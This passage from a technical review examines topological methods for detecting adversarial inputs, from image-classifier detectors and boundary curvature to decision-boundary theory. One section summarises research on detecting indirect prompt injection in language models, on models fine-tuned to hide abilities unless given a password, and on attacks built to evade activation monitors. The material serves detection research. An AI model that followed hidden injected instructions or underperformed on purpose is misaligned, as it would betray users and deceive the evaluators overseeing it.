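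They draw several sets of weights from this distribution and compute each layer's diagram for each set. Their measure is the variance of the diagrams, averaged over the layers. For example, suppose two sets of weights give a layer the spanning-tree strengths (8, 6, 4) and (10, 6, 2). The average is (9, 6, 3), and each list is a squared distance of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 from it, so the layer's variance is 2. A high value means the route an input takes depends on details of the weights that the training data did not determine.

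Yeh and Yang use the distribution of these values over many inputs to test whether new data differ from familiar data, not whether someone has slightly altered a single image. They prove that the distribution can shift by at most a constant C times the shift in the inputs. This stability is useful for ignoring small disturbances, but an adversarial change is itself a small disturbance. If C is small, an attack cannot shift the distribution much. C depends on the network and may be large, so the theorem neither rules out detection nor guarantees it.

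The 2025 paper *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* follows whole groups of examples through a network and concludes that the network cannot simplify the topology of unfamiliar examples the way it simplifies that of its training data.

### The sign of the boundary's curvature

Fawzi and colleagues' detector does use the decision boundary. The boundary's average curvature is negative near ordinary images, in line with the asymmetry mentioned earlier, but positive near adversarial ones.

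Here, F in the earlier curvature formula is the score of the image's current label minus the score of another label. When the image crosses the boundary between them, the two scores swap places in F and the curvature changes sign. Suppose a circle of radius r separates "cat" inside from "dog" outside. For a cat, F can be r² − ‖x‖², and the curvature is −1/r. If a small change moves the image just outside the circle, its label becomes "dog", F becomes ‖x‖² − r², and the curvature of the same circle becomes 1/r. If boundaries usually curve around ordinary images in this way, a positive curvature suggests that a small change has moved the image across a boundary.

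Computing every principal curvature would take too long for large images, so the detector averages the curvature in randomly chosen directions. It measures the curvature at the image itself instead of at the nearest boundary point, which is reasonable if the two are close. In a ReLU network, the exact second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere, so a user would have to choose how to approximate them.

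On CIFAR-10, the sign was correct for 97% of ordinary images and 96% of adversarial ones in one network, and for 94% and 93% in another. (The preprint's table swaps the two signs.) On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for the GoogLeNet network with the best threshold. It can also estimate the original label by finding the class with the highest positive curvature. The estimate was correct for 92% of adversarial images in GoogLeNet, 88% in CaffeNet and 74% in VGG-19.

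The detector needs no adversarial images for training, but it works only close to the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the adversarial changes by two and then by five, its accuracy fell. Gebhart and Schrater's detectors showed the opposite pattern, with fewer errors for larger changes. The two approaches might therefore complement each other, as Fawzi and colleagues suggest for their detector and others. But treating an image as adversarial whenever either detector flags it also combines their false alarms, so two detectors that each flag 2% of ordinary images could together flag up to 4%.

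### How to judge a detector

A detector should be tested on attacks that were not used to design it. To measure how much this matters, Goibert and colleagues trained each detector twice, once with examples of the attack and once with only ordinary images. The table shows the AUC for one attack on the SVHN network.

| Detector | Trained with the attack | Trained on ordinary images only |
|---|---|---|
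| Persistence diagrams | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| LID | 0.835 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.772 | 0.712 |

The rival methods lose about 0.06, while persistence diagrams lose only 0.011. Persistence diagrams also lost almost nothing when Goibert and colleagues switched to adversarially trained networks, where a successful attack has to be unusual. These results are encouraging, but the CIFAR-100 test still relied on knowledge of the attacks, even though the detector was trained on ordinary images. Goibert and colleagues adjusted the settings to each attack, which a user who does not know which attack to expect could not do.

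The comparison should also include simpler methods that use the same information. Raw Graph is one, but homology isn't the only difference between it and the persistence-diagram detector. Raw Graph compares long vectors edge by edge, while the detector compares diagrams that don't identify individual edges. A closer control would be a sorted list of the strongest edges. In the six-unit example, the spanning forest consists of exactly the five strongest edges for both inputs, so the sorted list would contain the same numbers as the diagram. If the list worked as well as the diagrams in a real network, the order in which components merge would add nothing useful. Goibert and colleagues did try using only the number of points in each diagram, which was as accurate as the full method in the two simplest settings.

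Random noise is another useful control. A detector that flags noisy images as often as adversarial ones may still be worth having, but it detects unusual images in general. Subgraph size in the first 2019 paper would have failed this test.

A detector must also be tested against an attacker who knows how it works, because earlier detectors were not particularly robust against such attackers (Gebhart and Schrater, 2017).

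When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is accurate on a balanced test set. Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 98 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, so only 98 of its 2,096 alarms (4.7%) are real.

The edge-count detector for MNIST falsely flagged 4% of ordinary images in the test with smaller changes and 3.1% in the test with larger ones. At the same attack rate, 2.4% and 3.1% of its alarms would be real. A detector that catches 98% of attacks could flag only about one ordinary input in 1,000 if half its alarms are to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is this reliable takes about 3,000 ordinary inputs with no false alarms, more than the 450 in that test.

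An AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not give the share of attacks caught at a particular false-alarm rate. If the scores of ordinary and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.873 means that a detector limited to 2% false alarms catches only about a third of attacks. The real curves may have other shapes, so a paper should report the share of attacks caught at a few low false-alarm rates.

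How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it only runs a slower second check, rechecking about 2% of inputs to catch 98% of attacks may be worthwhile. If it rejects the input or locks the user's account, then with the same detector it would treat about 20 ordinary users as attackers for every real attack it caught.

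## Detecting attacks on language and vision-language models from clouds of activations

An activation graph describes how a network processes one input, but researchers who study language models, and models that link images to text, have mostly applied persistent homology to many inputs at once. They record one list of activations for each input, treat each list as a point, and compare the shapes of the clouds of points from ordinary and attacked inputs. This approach needs a batch of inputs because a single point has no shape.

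### Six language models

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main attack was indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document that the model reads while working for a user. They used more than 62,000 prompts, each combining a user's request with a retrieved text that may contain a hidden instruction. They also fine-tuned two of the models to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. This imitates a developer who conceals a model's abilities during an evaluation.

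A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers. García-Redondo (2025), in *Topological Invariants for Data*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a layer and record the activations of each prompt's last token, typically 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually assume that the last token carries information about the whole prompt.
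2. Draw 64 clouds of 4,096 points each from the ordinary prompts, and 64 from the attacked ones.
3. Build the Vietoris–Rips complex of each cloud from the distances between its points, and compute the persistence of its pieces and loops.
4. Summarise each persistence diagram by 41 numbers, such as the mean death of the pieces and the number of loops.
5. Discard numbers that are strongly correlated with others. For Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models, this left between four and nine, depending on the layer.
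6. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 70% of the clouds and test it on the rest.

The classifier made no mistakes on the test clouds for prompt injection in any tested layer of the six models. Fay and colleagues also got perfect results with smaller clouds in the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, using 30 clouds of 100 points for each class, although the first layer was harder.

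### Fewer loops at larger scales

Fay and colleagues call the typical change "topological compression". Points from attacked prompts are further apart, and their clouds have fewer loops, which appear at larger scales and last longer. For Mistral 7B, the table gives the average for attacked clouds minus the average for ordinary ones.

| Layer | Scale at which loops appear | Lifetime of loops | Number of loops |
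|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −4 |
| 8 | +0.03 | +0.0002 | −119 |
| 16 | +0.24 | +0.005 | −155 |
| 24 | +0.57 | +0.012 | −154 |
| 32 | +14.7 | +0.32 | −166 |

The first layer is an exception, because the attacked points there are slightly closer together. Other models have exceptions too. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, attacked clouds have 136 more loops than ordinary ones. In Llama 3 70B, the largest, attacked clouds have more loops than ordinary ones in some layers and fewer in others.

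The results for the password are less consistent. In the fine-tuned Mistral model, loops appear at larger scales without the password in the first two of the five layers tested, but at larger scales with it in the other three. The classifier still separated the two kinds of cloud perfectly. A classifier trained separately for each layer can use a difference in either direction, so perfect accuracy in every layer does not imply that the password changes every layer in the same way.

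The mean death of the pieces was the most important number in most of these comparisons. As in an activation graph, the edges that merge pieces form a spanning tree, here the minimum spanning tree, which has the smallest total length. The mean death is the average length of this tree's edges, so it grows if the whole cloud expands.

The number of loops stays the same, so it carries some information about how the points are arranged, but it also depends on how many dimensions they occupy. Points along a line form no loops, while the same number scattered over a plane can form many. To find out whether persistent homology adds anything, one could train the same classifier on each cloud's variance, mean nearest-neighbour distance and estimated intrinsic dimension.

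Fay and colleagues measured how each prompt's activations changed from a baseline and calculated the average angle between these changes. In the deeper layers, the changes usually pointed in more varied directions for attacked prompts, which also suggests greater spread. But they do not report how accurately this simple measure would classify the clouds.

### Linear classifiers on single prompts

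They compared their method with linear classifiers that use the activations directly. The table shows the accuracy for Mistral 7B. The linear classifiers labeled individual prompts, using 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attacked prompts for training and testing, whereas the persistence method labeled clouds of 4,096.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis, one prompt | Logistic regression, one prompt | Persistence summary, one cloud |
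|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fay and colleagues conclude that the persistence summaries generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the linear methods have the harder task of classifying single prompts, and linear discriminant analysis almost never gets one wrong. If it classified all 4,096 prompts in a cloud and took a majority vote, it would identify the cloud correctly almost every time. Persistent homology therefore has no practical advantage as a detector on this dataset. Fay and colleagues say that their main interest is in explaining how the two kinds of activation differ.

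### Batches and single inputs

Large batches can make a tiny difference easy to detect. Suppose a measurement such as prompt length is normally distributed with the same spread for ordinary and attacked prompts, and the two averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies only 52% of single prompts correctly. When the measurement is averaged over batches of independent prompts, the same threshold is right 69% of the time for batches of 100 and 99.9% for batches of 4,096. The mean death of the pieces is an average over thousands of edges, so it also varies less in larger clouds.

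The test clouds in the language-model study were also not independent of the training clouds. The 128 clouds contain 524,288 points, so if they came from the full collection of about 62,000 prompts, each prompt appears in more than eight clouds on average. Nearly every prompt in a test cloud would also appear in a training cloud. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the two collections differ, but not that ordinary prompts from another source would be classified as ordinary. The password experiment had only 3,347 questions, so clouds of 4,096 points would have to repeat some of them.

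A batch detector would also struggle to detect a single attack, because one attack in a batch of 100 prompts barely changes the average edge length. An alarm would not identify which prompt caused it, either. One could instead add each new prompt to a fixed cloud of ordinary ones and measure the change. If the new prompt's point lies well outside the cloud, the minimum spanning tree gains one edge, whose length is the distance to the nearest existing point, so a nearest-neighbour search gives the same number without computing homology.

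Fay and colleagues also have a method that produces a diagram for a single prompt. They plot each unit as a point whose coordinates are its activations in two consecutive layers. Most points lie near a diagonal line because activations change little between the layers, but units that change more can form loops around empty areas. In Mistral 7B, ordinary prompts have a greater total loop lifetime than attacked prompts in early layers, but attacked prompts overtake them around layer 12. In Phi-3-mini, attacked prompts never overtake ordinary ones.

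This difference persists after rescaling the activations in each layer to the same mean and variance, so it is not just a difference in size. It disappears when Fay and colleagues shuffle the units, which breaks the link between a unit's values in the two layers. But the ordinary correlation between the layers would also persist after rescaling and disappear after shuffling, so it would make a good baseline. The published curves are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind and do not show how often the method would classify a single prompt correctly.

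### Attack, topic or style

The hidden instructions in the attacked prompts come from collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety, so the attacked prompts differ from the ordinary ones in subject as well as in containing an extra command. Batches of ordinary prompts might also form different clouds if one is about chemistry and the other about cooking, or if one contains formal letters and the other chat messages. If the classifier has only learned to detect differences in subject or style, it could raise an alarm whenever users start asking about something new.

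As controls, Fay and colleagues shuffled the units and also split the ordinary prompts and the attacked prompts each into two random groups. Within each pair of groups, they found almost no difference in how the activations spread out locally. These controls rule out chance differences between samples, but not an effect of the text itself, because random groups from the same collection have the same mix of topics and styles.

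Another of their results suggests that the text of the prompt matters. For each prompt, they compared the variation among its 30 nearest neighbours in the main direction with the variation in all other directions. In the middle layers, variation was more evenly spread for attacks that the model carried out or ignored than for ordinary prompts, and it was typically more concentrated in one direction for attacks that the model refused. If the measure reflected the attack's success, ignored attacks should have resembled ordinary prompts. This measure does not use persistent homology, so the test would need repeating with persistence diagrams.

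A better control would keep the instruction's wording the same and change only who gives it. One group of prompts would include an instruction hidden in the retrieved document, and a second would include the same instruction as an open request from the user. A third would include documents matched for subject, length and style that don't tell the model to do anything. If only the hidden instructions produced a distinct cloud, the signature would probably reflect the attack. If all three groups looked alike, topic or style would be the simpler explanation.

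For the password experiment, one could give the same prompts to the model before fine-tuning. That model has not learned what the password does, so any difference between its clouds with and without the password would come from the password's text.

Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from a public competition, including some designed to evade a different activation-based detector. The median death of the pieces rose from 56.1 for ordinary prompts to 58.9 for attacks, and the number of loops fell from 12 to 4. However, the attacked cloud had fewer distinct points, since it started with 50 pieces and the ordinary cloud with 64. This difference alone could widen the gaps between points and reduce the number of loops. The test also does not show whether an attacker who knew about the topological detector could evade it.

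García-Redondo calls the common pattern across models and attacks surprising and writes that a more thorough investigation is needed before drawing any conclusions.

### Images and their descriptions

The models CLIP and BLIP convert images and text into points in a shared space. They classify a picture by finding the description, such as "a photo of a dog", whose point is closest to the picture's. Slightly altering the pixels can change the label, as with the image classifiers in earlier sections.

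Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, compare the cloud of image points X with the cloud of text points Y. For each dimension i, they add up the lifetimes of all the features, raised to a power α:

Persᵢ(X) = Σ (death − birth)^α.

They then add up the differences between the two clouds:

total-persistence loss = Σᵢ |Persᵢ(X) − Persᵢ(Y)|.

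For example, suppose α = 1, the image points lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the text points lie at 0, 1 and 2. The edges joining the image points have lengths 1 and 2, and those joining the text points both have length 1, so the loss is 3 − 2 = 1. If an attack moves the last image point from 3 to 4, the loss rises to 2.

The loss does not depend on which image goes with which description. If an attack exactly swapped the positions of all the cat and dog images, every label would be wrong but the loss would be the same. Vu and colleagues assume that real attacks instead leave the altered images more scattered than ordinary images with the same label. In simulations, they found that more scattered clusters have longer minimum spanning trees.

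To test this on real models, they replaced ordinary images one at a time with altered versions that the model labeled differently. The total-persistence loss rose steadily in nearly all experiments as the share of altered images increased. A second measure, which compares the persistence diagrams at several scales, rose in some settings and fell in others. This experiment controls for topic much better than the language-model study because each altered image shows the same scene as the original. Random noise or image compression might also scatter the points, so they would be useful controls.

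Connected pieces provided most of the useful information, and loops and cavities were less effective. The main signal is therefore a length, as in the language-model study.

### Detecting a batch of altered images

Vu and colleagues use this signal in a two-sample test, which decides whether two batches are likely to come from the same source. The test relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two images are. It estimates

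average k within batch 1 + average k within batch 2 − 2 × average k between the batches.

The result is close to zero if images resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own, and it grows as the batches become more distinct.

They add topology to an existing test of this kind, SAMMD. For each image, they calculate how the loss would change if its point moved slightly. This requires a reference set of 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for ImageNet, which they combine with the batch to form one cloud. The new kernel is

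k = [(1 − ε₀) × topological similarity + ε₀] × similarity of the image points,

where ε₀ is a number that controls the influence of topology.

Each test compared a batch of ordinary images with a batch of altered ones, with 50 images per batch for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. The tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch. The arithmetic in the previous section suggests this would be too high where attacks are rare. On CIFAR-10, SAMMD and its topological versions detected almost every altered batch for many attacks, and the version with total persistence was only slightly better than SAMMD for two of them. Its advantage was often larger on ImageNet. The table shows its gain in accuracy over SAMMD for one common attack, where a change of 1/255 is one grey level.

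| Model | Pixel changes up to 1/255 | Pixel changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| BLIP ViT-B/14 | 1.5% | 0% |
| BLIP ViT-B/129 | 16.7% | 0% |

The two zeros occur because both methods detected every altered batch. Each test had only 100 trials, so a detection rate could be off by several percentage points, and the smallest gains may be due to chance. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where most of the team works, announced that the method "consistently and significantly outperformed existing defenses", which overstates the CIFAR-10 results.

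The gains may not come entirely from topology, because the new kernel compares the model's outputs and image points, whereas the original SAMMD kernel takes the images as input. Setting ε₀ to 1 would remove only the topological part, so comparing that version with the full one would isolate the effect of topology.

These detection rates are also for batches in which every image is altered, so they do not show how well the test would find one altered image among 49 ordinary ones. Vu and colleagues calculated the topological features of each of 500 CIFAR-10 images and found different distributions for ordinary and altered images, but they report detection rates only for batches.

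Simpler methods can score each input. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) measures how similar an image is to a few chosen text prompts. In its examples, two prompts clearly separated ordinary from altered images for most attacks. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) compares a model's predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together. Combining the text and image normally makes the prediction more certain, but can make it less certain when the two form an attack that isn't apparent in either one alone.

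Intrinsic dimension would be another natural baseline for a detector. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines whether CLIP's vulnerability is related to the dimension of its "perceptual manifolds", but does not test a detector. A fair comparison would give every method the same images, attacks and batch sizes, including a batch size of one.

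## Judging whether boundary topology explains adversarial vulnerability

A topological feature can help to detect an attack without being the reason the attack works. If the topology of a decision boundary explains why small changes alter a classifier's answer, four things should be true:

1. Topology varies with vulnerability. Among equally accurate classifiers, the ones that are easier to attack have systematically different Betti numbers.
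2. Changing the topology, and as little else as possible, changes the vulnerability.
3. Some mechanism leads from a piece or hole in the boundary to a small margin.
4. Topology predicts something that margin and curvature do not.

The margin is hard to improve on as a predictor of vulnerability. An attack of size ε can change an input's label if the input's margin is below ε but not if it is above, so exact margins already determine which inputs are vulnerable. For the same reason, the margin explains very little, since saying that the boundary is close to an input is just another way of saying that the input is vulnerable. Topology could explain more by predicting small margins from something known before training, such as the shape of the data or the widths of the layers. It could also predict something the margin doesn't determine, such as which wrong label an attack will produce.

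### A flat boundary that is easy to cross

A linear classifier for 28 × 28 images might multiply each of the 784 pixel values by +1 or −1, add up the results to get a score, and change the label when the score falls below zero. If an image scores 10, lowering every pixel with weight +1 by 0.013 and raising every pixel with weight −1 by the same amount reduces the score by 784 × 0.013 ≈ 10.2. The score becomes about −0.2, so the label changes.

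If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.013 is about three grey levels. Some pixels may be unable to change in the required direction because they are already completely black or white. If half the pixels can't, the others have to change by about 0.026.

A score of 10 is not unusually close to zero. If the pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Random changes of 0.013 per pixel typically move the score by about 0.36, so they would almost never change the label.

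The classifier is easy to attack even though its boundary is as simple as possible, a flat sheet with β0 = 1, no holes and no curvature.

A second linear classifier gives one pixel a weight of 28 and ignores the rest. Its boundary is also flat, and an image with a score of 10 has the same margin as before, 10/28 ≈ 0.36. But an attacker who may change every pixel still has to change that one pixel by 0.36, or 91 grey levels, because the other 783 don't affect the score. The two classifiers have the same Betti numbers, curvature and margin, but the second withstands a change per pixel 28 times as large. The margin therefore depends on how one measures the size of a change.

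### Twenty-five pieces with wide margins

Suppose the boundary consists of 25 circles of radius 1 in the plane, with their centres 10 apart on a square grid, so β0 = β1 = 25. Inputs inside the circles are blue and those outside are red. If every blue input is within 0.5 of a centre and every red input is at least 1.5 from all the centres, every margin is at least 0.5. Moving the inputs to within 0.01 of the circles would make them all vulnerable without changing the boundary.

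The same construction works in image space. If we choose 25 random black-and-white images of 784 pixels, any two of them differ in about half their pixels, so they are about √392 ≈ 19.8 apart. A classifier that labels an image blue if it lies within 5 of any of them, and red otherwise, has a boundary made of 25 separate spheres. A blue image within 1 of its sphere's centre has a margin of at least 4, which is 11 times the margin in the linear example. Another random black-and-white image would be red, with a margin of about 15.

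These examples rule out a general law that complicated boundaries are vulnerable and simple ones are safe, but complexity and vulnerability could still be correlated among the networks people train in practice. For instance, a network that overfits might surround individual training points with small pieces of boundary, which would increase β0 and reduce the margins of nearby inputs.

### Distance in a persistence diagram

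One could reply that these counterexamples concern Betti numbers, while persistent homology also records scale. The plain labelled Vietoris–Rips complex connects a red point and a blue point when the threshold reaches the distance between them. Let s be the smallest distance between samples of opposite classes. Isolated points do not count as components, so the first component appears at s.

When the labels are a network's predictions, the straight line between these two closest samples must cross the decision boundary, so at least one of them has a margin of s/2 or less. In the earlier example with twelve red and twelve blue points on two rings, s is 0.2, so at least one point has a margin of 0.1 or less. For the network whose boundary is the circle of radius 1, every margin is exactly 0.1.

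The diagram gives only an upper limit on the smallest margin. The network with thin spikes towards the red points has the same diagram, but its margins are 0.001. The limit is also likely to be loose for images. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues studied, nearly every image had a margin below 0.25. A diagram could show even one such margin only if two images with different labels were within 0.5 of each other, a difference of about two grey levels per channel. Photographs of different objects normally differ by far more.

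Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* argues that distance-based persistent homology generally fails to give meaningful measurements in high dimensions. If points are drawn uniformly at random from all possible 784-pixel images, 95% of the distances between them fall between about 11.0 and 11.9. Most of the points therefore become connected at nearly the same threshold. Real images are less evenly spread, so the effect on them should be weaker.

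The diagram's information about margins is geometric, since finding s takes only a nearest-neighbour search, without any triangles or loops. The locally scaled complex, which Ramamurthy and colleagues used for their image experiments, removes even this information, because scaling up all the distances in the dataset does not change its diagram. A study that uses persistence to predict vulnerability should therefore compare its results with predictions from nearest-neighbour distances alone.

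### Corridors through the surrounding class

The width theorems support the topological explanation better because they provide a mechanism. Suppose blue inputs form a ball and red inputs surround it. By the theorem of Beise and colleagues, if no layer of a network is wider than its input, every connected piece of its decision regions is unbounded. If the network labels the whole ball blue, the blue region must therefore extend through the red class to infinity. Red inputs inside this extension get the wrong label, and those beside it are close to the boundary.

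Under the conditions set by Nguyen and colleagues, a similar corridor must join the separate pieces of a class, as one did in their experiment with rotated digits. Topology explains the small margin of inputs near such a corridor. The data and the layer widths are enough to deduce, before training the network or measuring any distance, that the corridor will exist.

But the theorems set no minimum width for the corridor, so it may affect very few inputs. For example, suppose a blue disc of radius 1 in the plane lies inside a red ring that extends from radius 2 to radius 3. A corridor of width 0.01 covers only 0.06% of the ring, and 1.3% of the ring lies in the corridor or within 0.1 of it.

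In image space, the number of inputs affected depends mainly on the corridor's shape. Suppose red inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 10 in 784 dimensions, with a small blue ball at the centre. Compare two ways for the blue region to escape:

- A thin tube runs outwards from the ball in one direction. Fewer than one red input in 10^780 lies within 1 of it.
- A thin sheet passes through the ball, with one edge just behind it, and extends to infinity in all the other directions it spans. About 99.5% of red inputs lie within 1 of it.

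If the sheet is 0.002 thick, it contains only about 0.2% of the red inputs, so the network would be 99.8% accurate on red inputs even though almost all of them would be close to a wrong label. A corridor could therefore explain vulnerability around nearly every input. But the tube and the sheet have the same topology. In both cases, each region and the boundary are in one piece with no holes. The theorem requires some corridor, but the corridor's geometry determines whether it affects almost no inputs or almost all of them.

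An input at distance 0.3 from the sheet gets the wrong label if it moves 0.301 towards the sheet, but if it moves 0.4, it passes through and gets its original label back. If sheets like this were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, slightly lengthening a successful attack would often undo it, and this is easy to test.

### Corridors in trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues found paths from adversarial images to ordinary images with the same predicted label. This result fits corridors better than isolated pockets, but it would also fit a large region that passes close to many images of other classes. Swaminathan and Akgün filled loops, and their result also fits both possibilities. They treat how close the boundary is to natural images as a separate, local question that cannot be answered from connectedness.

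The distance measurements are harder to reconcile with a few flat corridors. A flat sheet is close to an input in only one direction, but Paiton and colleagues found that the ordinary network's boundary was close to most images in at least ten perpendicular directions. Corridors would have to bend around each image or approach it from many sides to produce this pattern, and neither theorem implies that they do.

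Vulnerability also occurs in networks whose layers are not narrow enough to force corridors. Convolutional networks usually have layers too wide for the theorems to apply, and they were among the first networks in which researchers found adversarial examples. Corridors forced by narrow layers therefore cannot be the general explanation, even if they contribute in some networks.

Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that narrow networks are easier to attack needs a direct test. One could train networks with 784 and 1,000 hidden units on their rotated digits, select pairs with the same accuracy, and attack the red images. If corridors contribute to vulnerability, the wider networks should have larger margins on red images between the two groups of blue ones, at least when training produces separate blue regions. Because width also affects networks in other ways, the test should include several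 widths on each side of the limit. A sudden change in vulnerability at the limit would support the topological account, while a gradual change would suggest that another effect of width is responsible.

### Bridges in generative defences

A similar argument applies to invert-and-classify defences. The defender trains a generative model to turn random noise into data that resemble the training data. For each input, the defence searches for the model's closest output and classifies that instead, to try to undo any attack.

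Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, show how topology can undermine this approach. Suppose the data form several separate pieces, and the model's input noise comes from fewer bell-shaped clusters. If the pieces are far enough apart compared with the noise in the data, the region where the model's outputs are dense has the wrong number of pieces. The model is a continuous function, so it cannot split one cluster in two, and it also produces points between the pieces, where there are no real data. The defence may then replace an attacked input with one of these points.

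The experiment used three datasets in the plane. An ordinary model used one cluster fewer than the number of classes, while a class-aware model used one cluster per class. Each test moved points on the data curves outwards or inwards by 0.2 and then applied the defence. The table gives the average distance between the defence's output and the original point.

| Data | Ordinary model | Class-aware model |
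|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Two concentric circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With the ordinary model, the defence increased the error: its output was on average more than three times as far from the original point as the attacked point was. The class-aware model reduced the error by more than 70%, but on the spirals its output was still further from the original point than the attacked point was.

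Removing bridges may explain only part of the improvement. The class-aware defence also started a search on each class's curve, while the ordinary one could start on the wrong curve and get stuck there. Jang and colleagues identify bad starting points as a separate cause of failure. When they later gave both methods the same number of starting points, the class-aware model still came closer to an ideal defence, but they show this only in pictures of the decision boundaries.

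This is the clearest case in which topology supplies a mechanism and changing the topology appears to help. But the mismatch is between the data and the generative model, and it explains why a defence fails, not why the classifier was vulnerable. In their last experiment, Jang and colleagues deliberately used an overfitted classifier so that its boundary would run close to the data.

Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024), in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*, suggest that a network's early layers repeatedly fold the cloud of activations, bringing distant images close together, and that this may make the network vulnerable. They passed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images through a 104-layer network and estimated how many dimensions the cloud occupied. The estimate rose from 32 for the images themselves to 94 after the first group of layers, then fell to 3 at the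 output.

An attack has to turn a small change in the input into a large change in a layer, but folding alone does the opposite. For folding to explain attacks, a small change to the input would also need to push the activations from one fold to another, and later layers would need to separate those folds. Gafvert and colleagues did not test this or measure any attacks. Their account also concerns the cloud of activations, not the decision boundary. Similarly, the claims about "holes" in activation graphs and Goibert and colleagues' hypothesis about under-optimised edges concern signals inside the network rather than the boundary.

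### Changing the topology on purpose

Adversarial training is an obvious intervention to study because it greatly reduces vulnerability. Its effects on geometry are well documented. Besides the results of Paiton and colleagues, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks had larger average margins than ordinary ones on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The training used adversarial examples that limited the change to each pixel, but it also increased the Euclidean distance to the boundary for many images.

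Neither study measured Betti numbers before and after adversarial training. The labelled complex would be a poor tool for this comparison, because any difference would come from the sampled inputs on which the two networks' predictions disagree. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one, so a change in the Betti numbers might reflect only that network's extra mistakes.

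Filling loops would be a better test, because it examines regions between the sampled inputs. One could apply Swaminathan and Akgün's procedure to a network before and after adversarial training. If it filled every loop both times, the one topological property the procedure tests would be unchanged, even though the margins had grown several times larger.

One can also change the topology directly. In *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018) add to the training loss a penalty for extra pieces of boundary. The penalty depends on how much the classifier's scores would have to change to remove each piece. They call this amount the piece's robustness, but it measures changes to the score function, not to an input.

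In the paper's main illustration, the boundary consists of a U-shaped curve and two loops. Inside the left loop, the score falls to −0.55. Of all the routes from this loop to the curve, the one with the lowest peak score reaches 0.21. Raising the scores inside the loop by up to 0.55 would fill it, and lowering the scores along that route by up to 0.21 would join it to the curve. The loop's robustness is the smaller of these two changes, 0.21. The right loop's robustness is 0.83. The penalty is the sum of the squared robustness values of all the pieces except the most robust, 0.21² + 0.83² ≈ 0.73. Training reduces the penalty by pushing the scores at the points that determine these values towards zero.

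Filling a piece and joining it to another both reduce β0 by one, but they can have opposite effects on margins. Suppose a red input lies 0.1 from a small blue pocket and 2 from the rest of the boundary. Filling the pocket increases the input's margin to 2. Joining the pocket to the main blue region with a corridor leaves the margin at 0.1 or less and brings the boundary closer to any red inputs along the corridor. In the illustration, two training samples of the opposite class lie between the left loop and the curve, where the easier option would put a corridor. A penalty on extra pieces can therefore create the kind of corridor that is supposed to make narrow networks vulnerable.

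Chen and colleagues tested the penalty with kernel logistic regression, a classifier that compares each input with the training examples. They evaluated the scores on a 300 × 300 grid for two-dimensional data, but for higher-dimensional data they used only the training points, each joined to its three nearest neighbours. The higher-dimensional version therefore cannot detect or remove a pocket that contains no training point.

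The penalty reduced the average test error from 17.2% to 16.9% on six artificial datasets, some with up to 20% of the training labels changed at random. On six datasets from a public repository, it reduced the average from 13.9% to 12.6%, mostly because of a large improvement on one dataset of only 106 examples. (These averages come from the preprint's individual results. Two of the averages it prints do not match them, and both mistakes make the penalty look more effective.)

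Chen and colleagues tested no adversarial attacks, so their results do not show whether a boundary with fewer pieces is harder to attack. *Persistence-based topological optimization* also describes the likely benefit as less overfitting. *Topological Regularization via Persistence-Sensitive Optimization* (2020) extends this kind of control to neural networks by removing small topological features from the learned function during training. It notes that most practical work has focused on connected pieces.

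One could test whether simplifying the boundary improves robustness by training the same network with and without a topological penalty and attacking both versions. One would also need to record whether each lost piece was filled or joined to another. If filling pieces improved robustness and joining them did not, β0 would be the wrong quantity to control. It would also be useful to test a penalty that increases margins directly, because the topological penalty might work only by increasing margins less efficiently.

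### Explanations that do not need topology

Some rival accounts are based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. Bell and colleagues cite Shafahi and colleagues, who used inequalities about high-dimensional spheres and cubes to argue that a correctly classified input is quite likely to have an adversarial example nearby.

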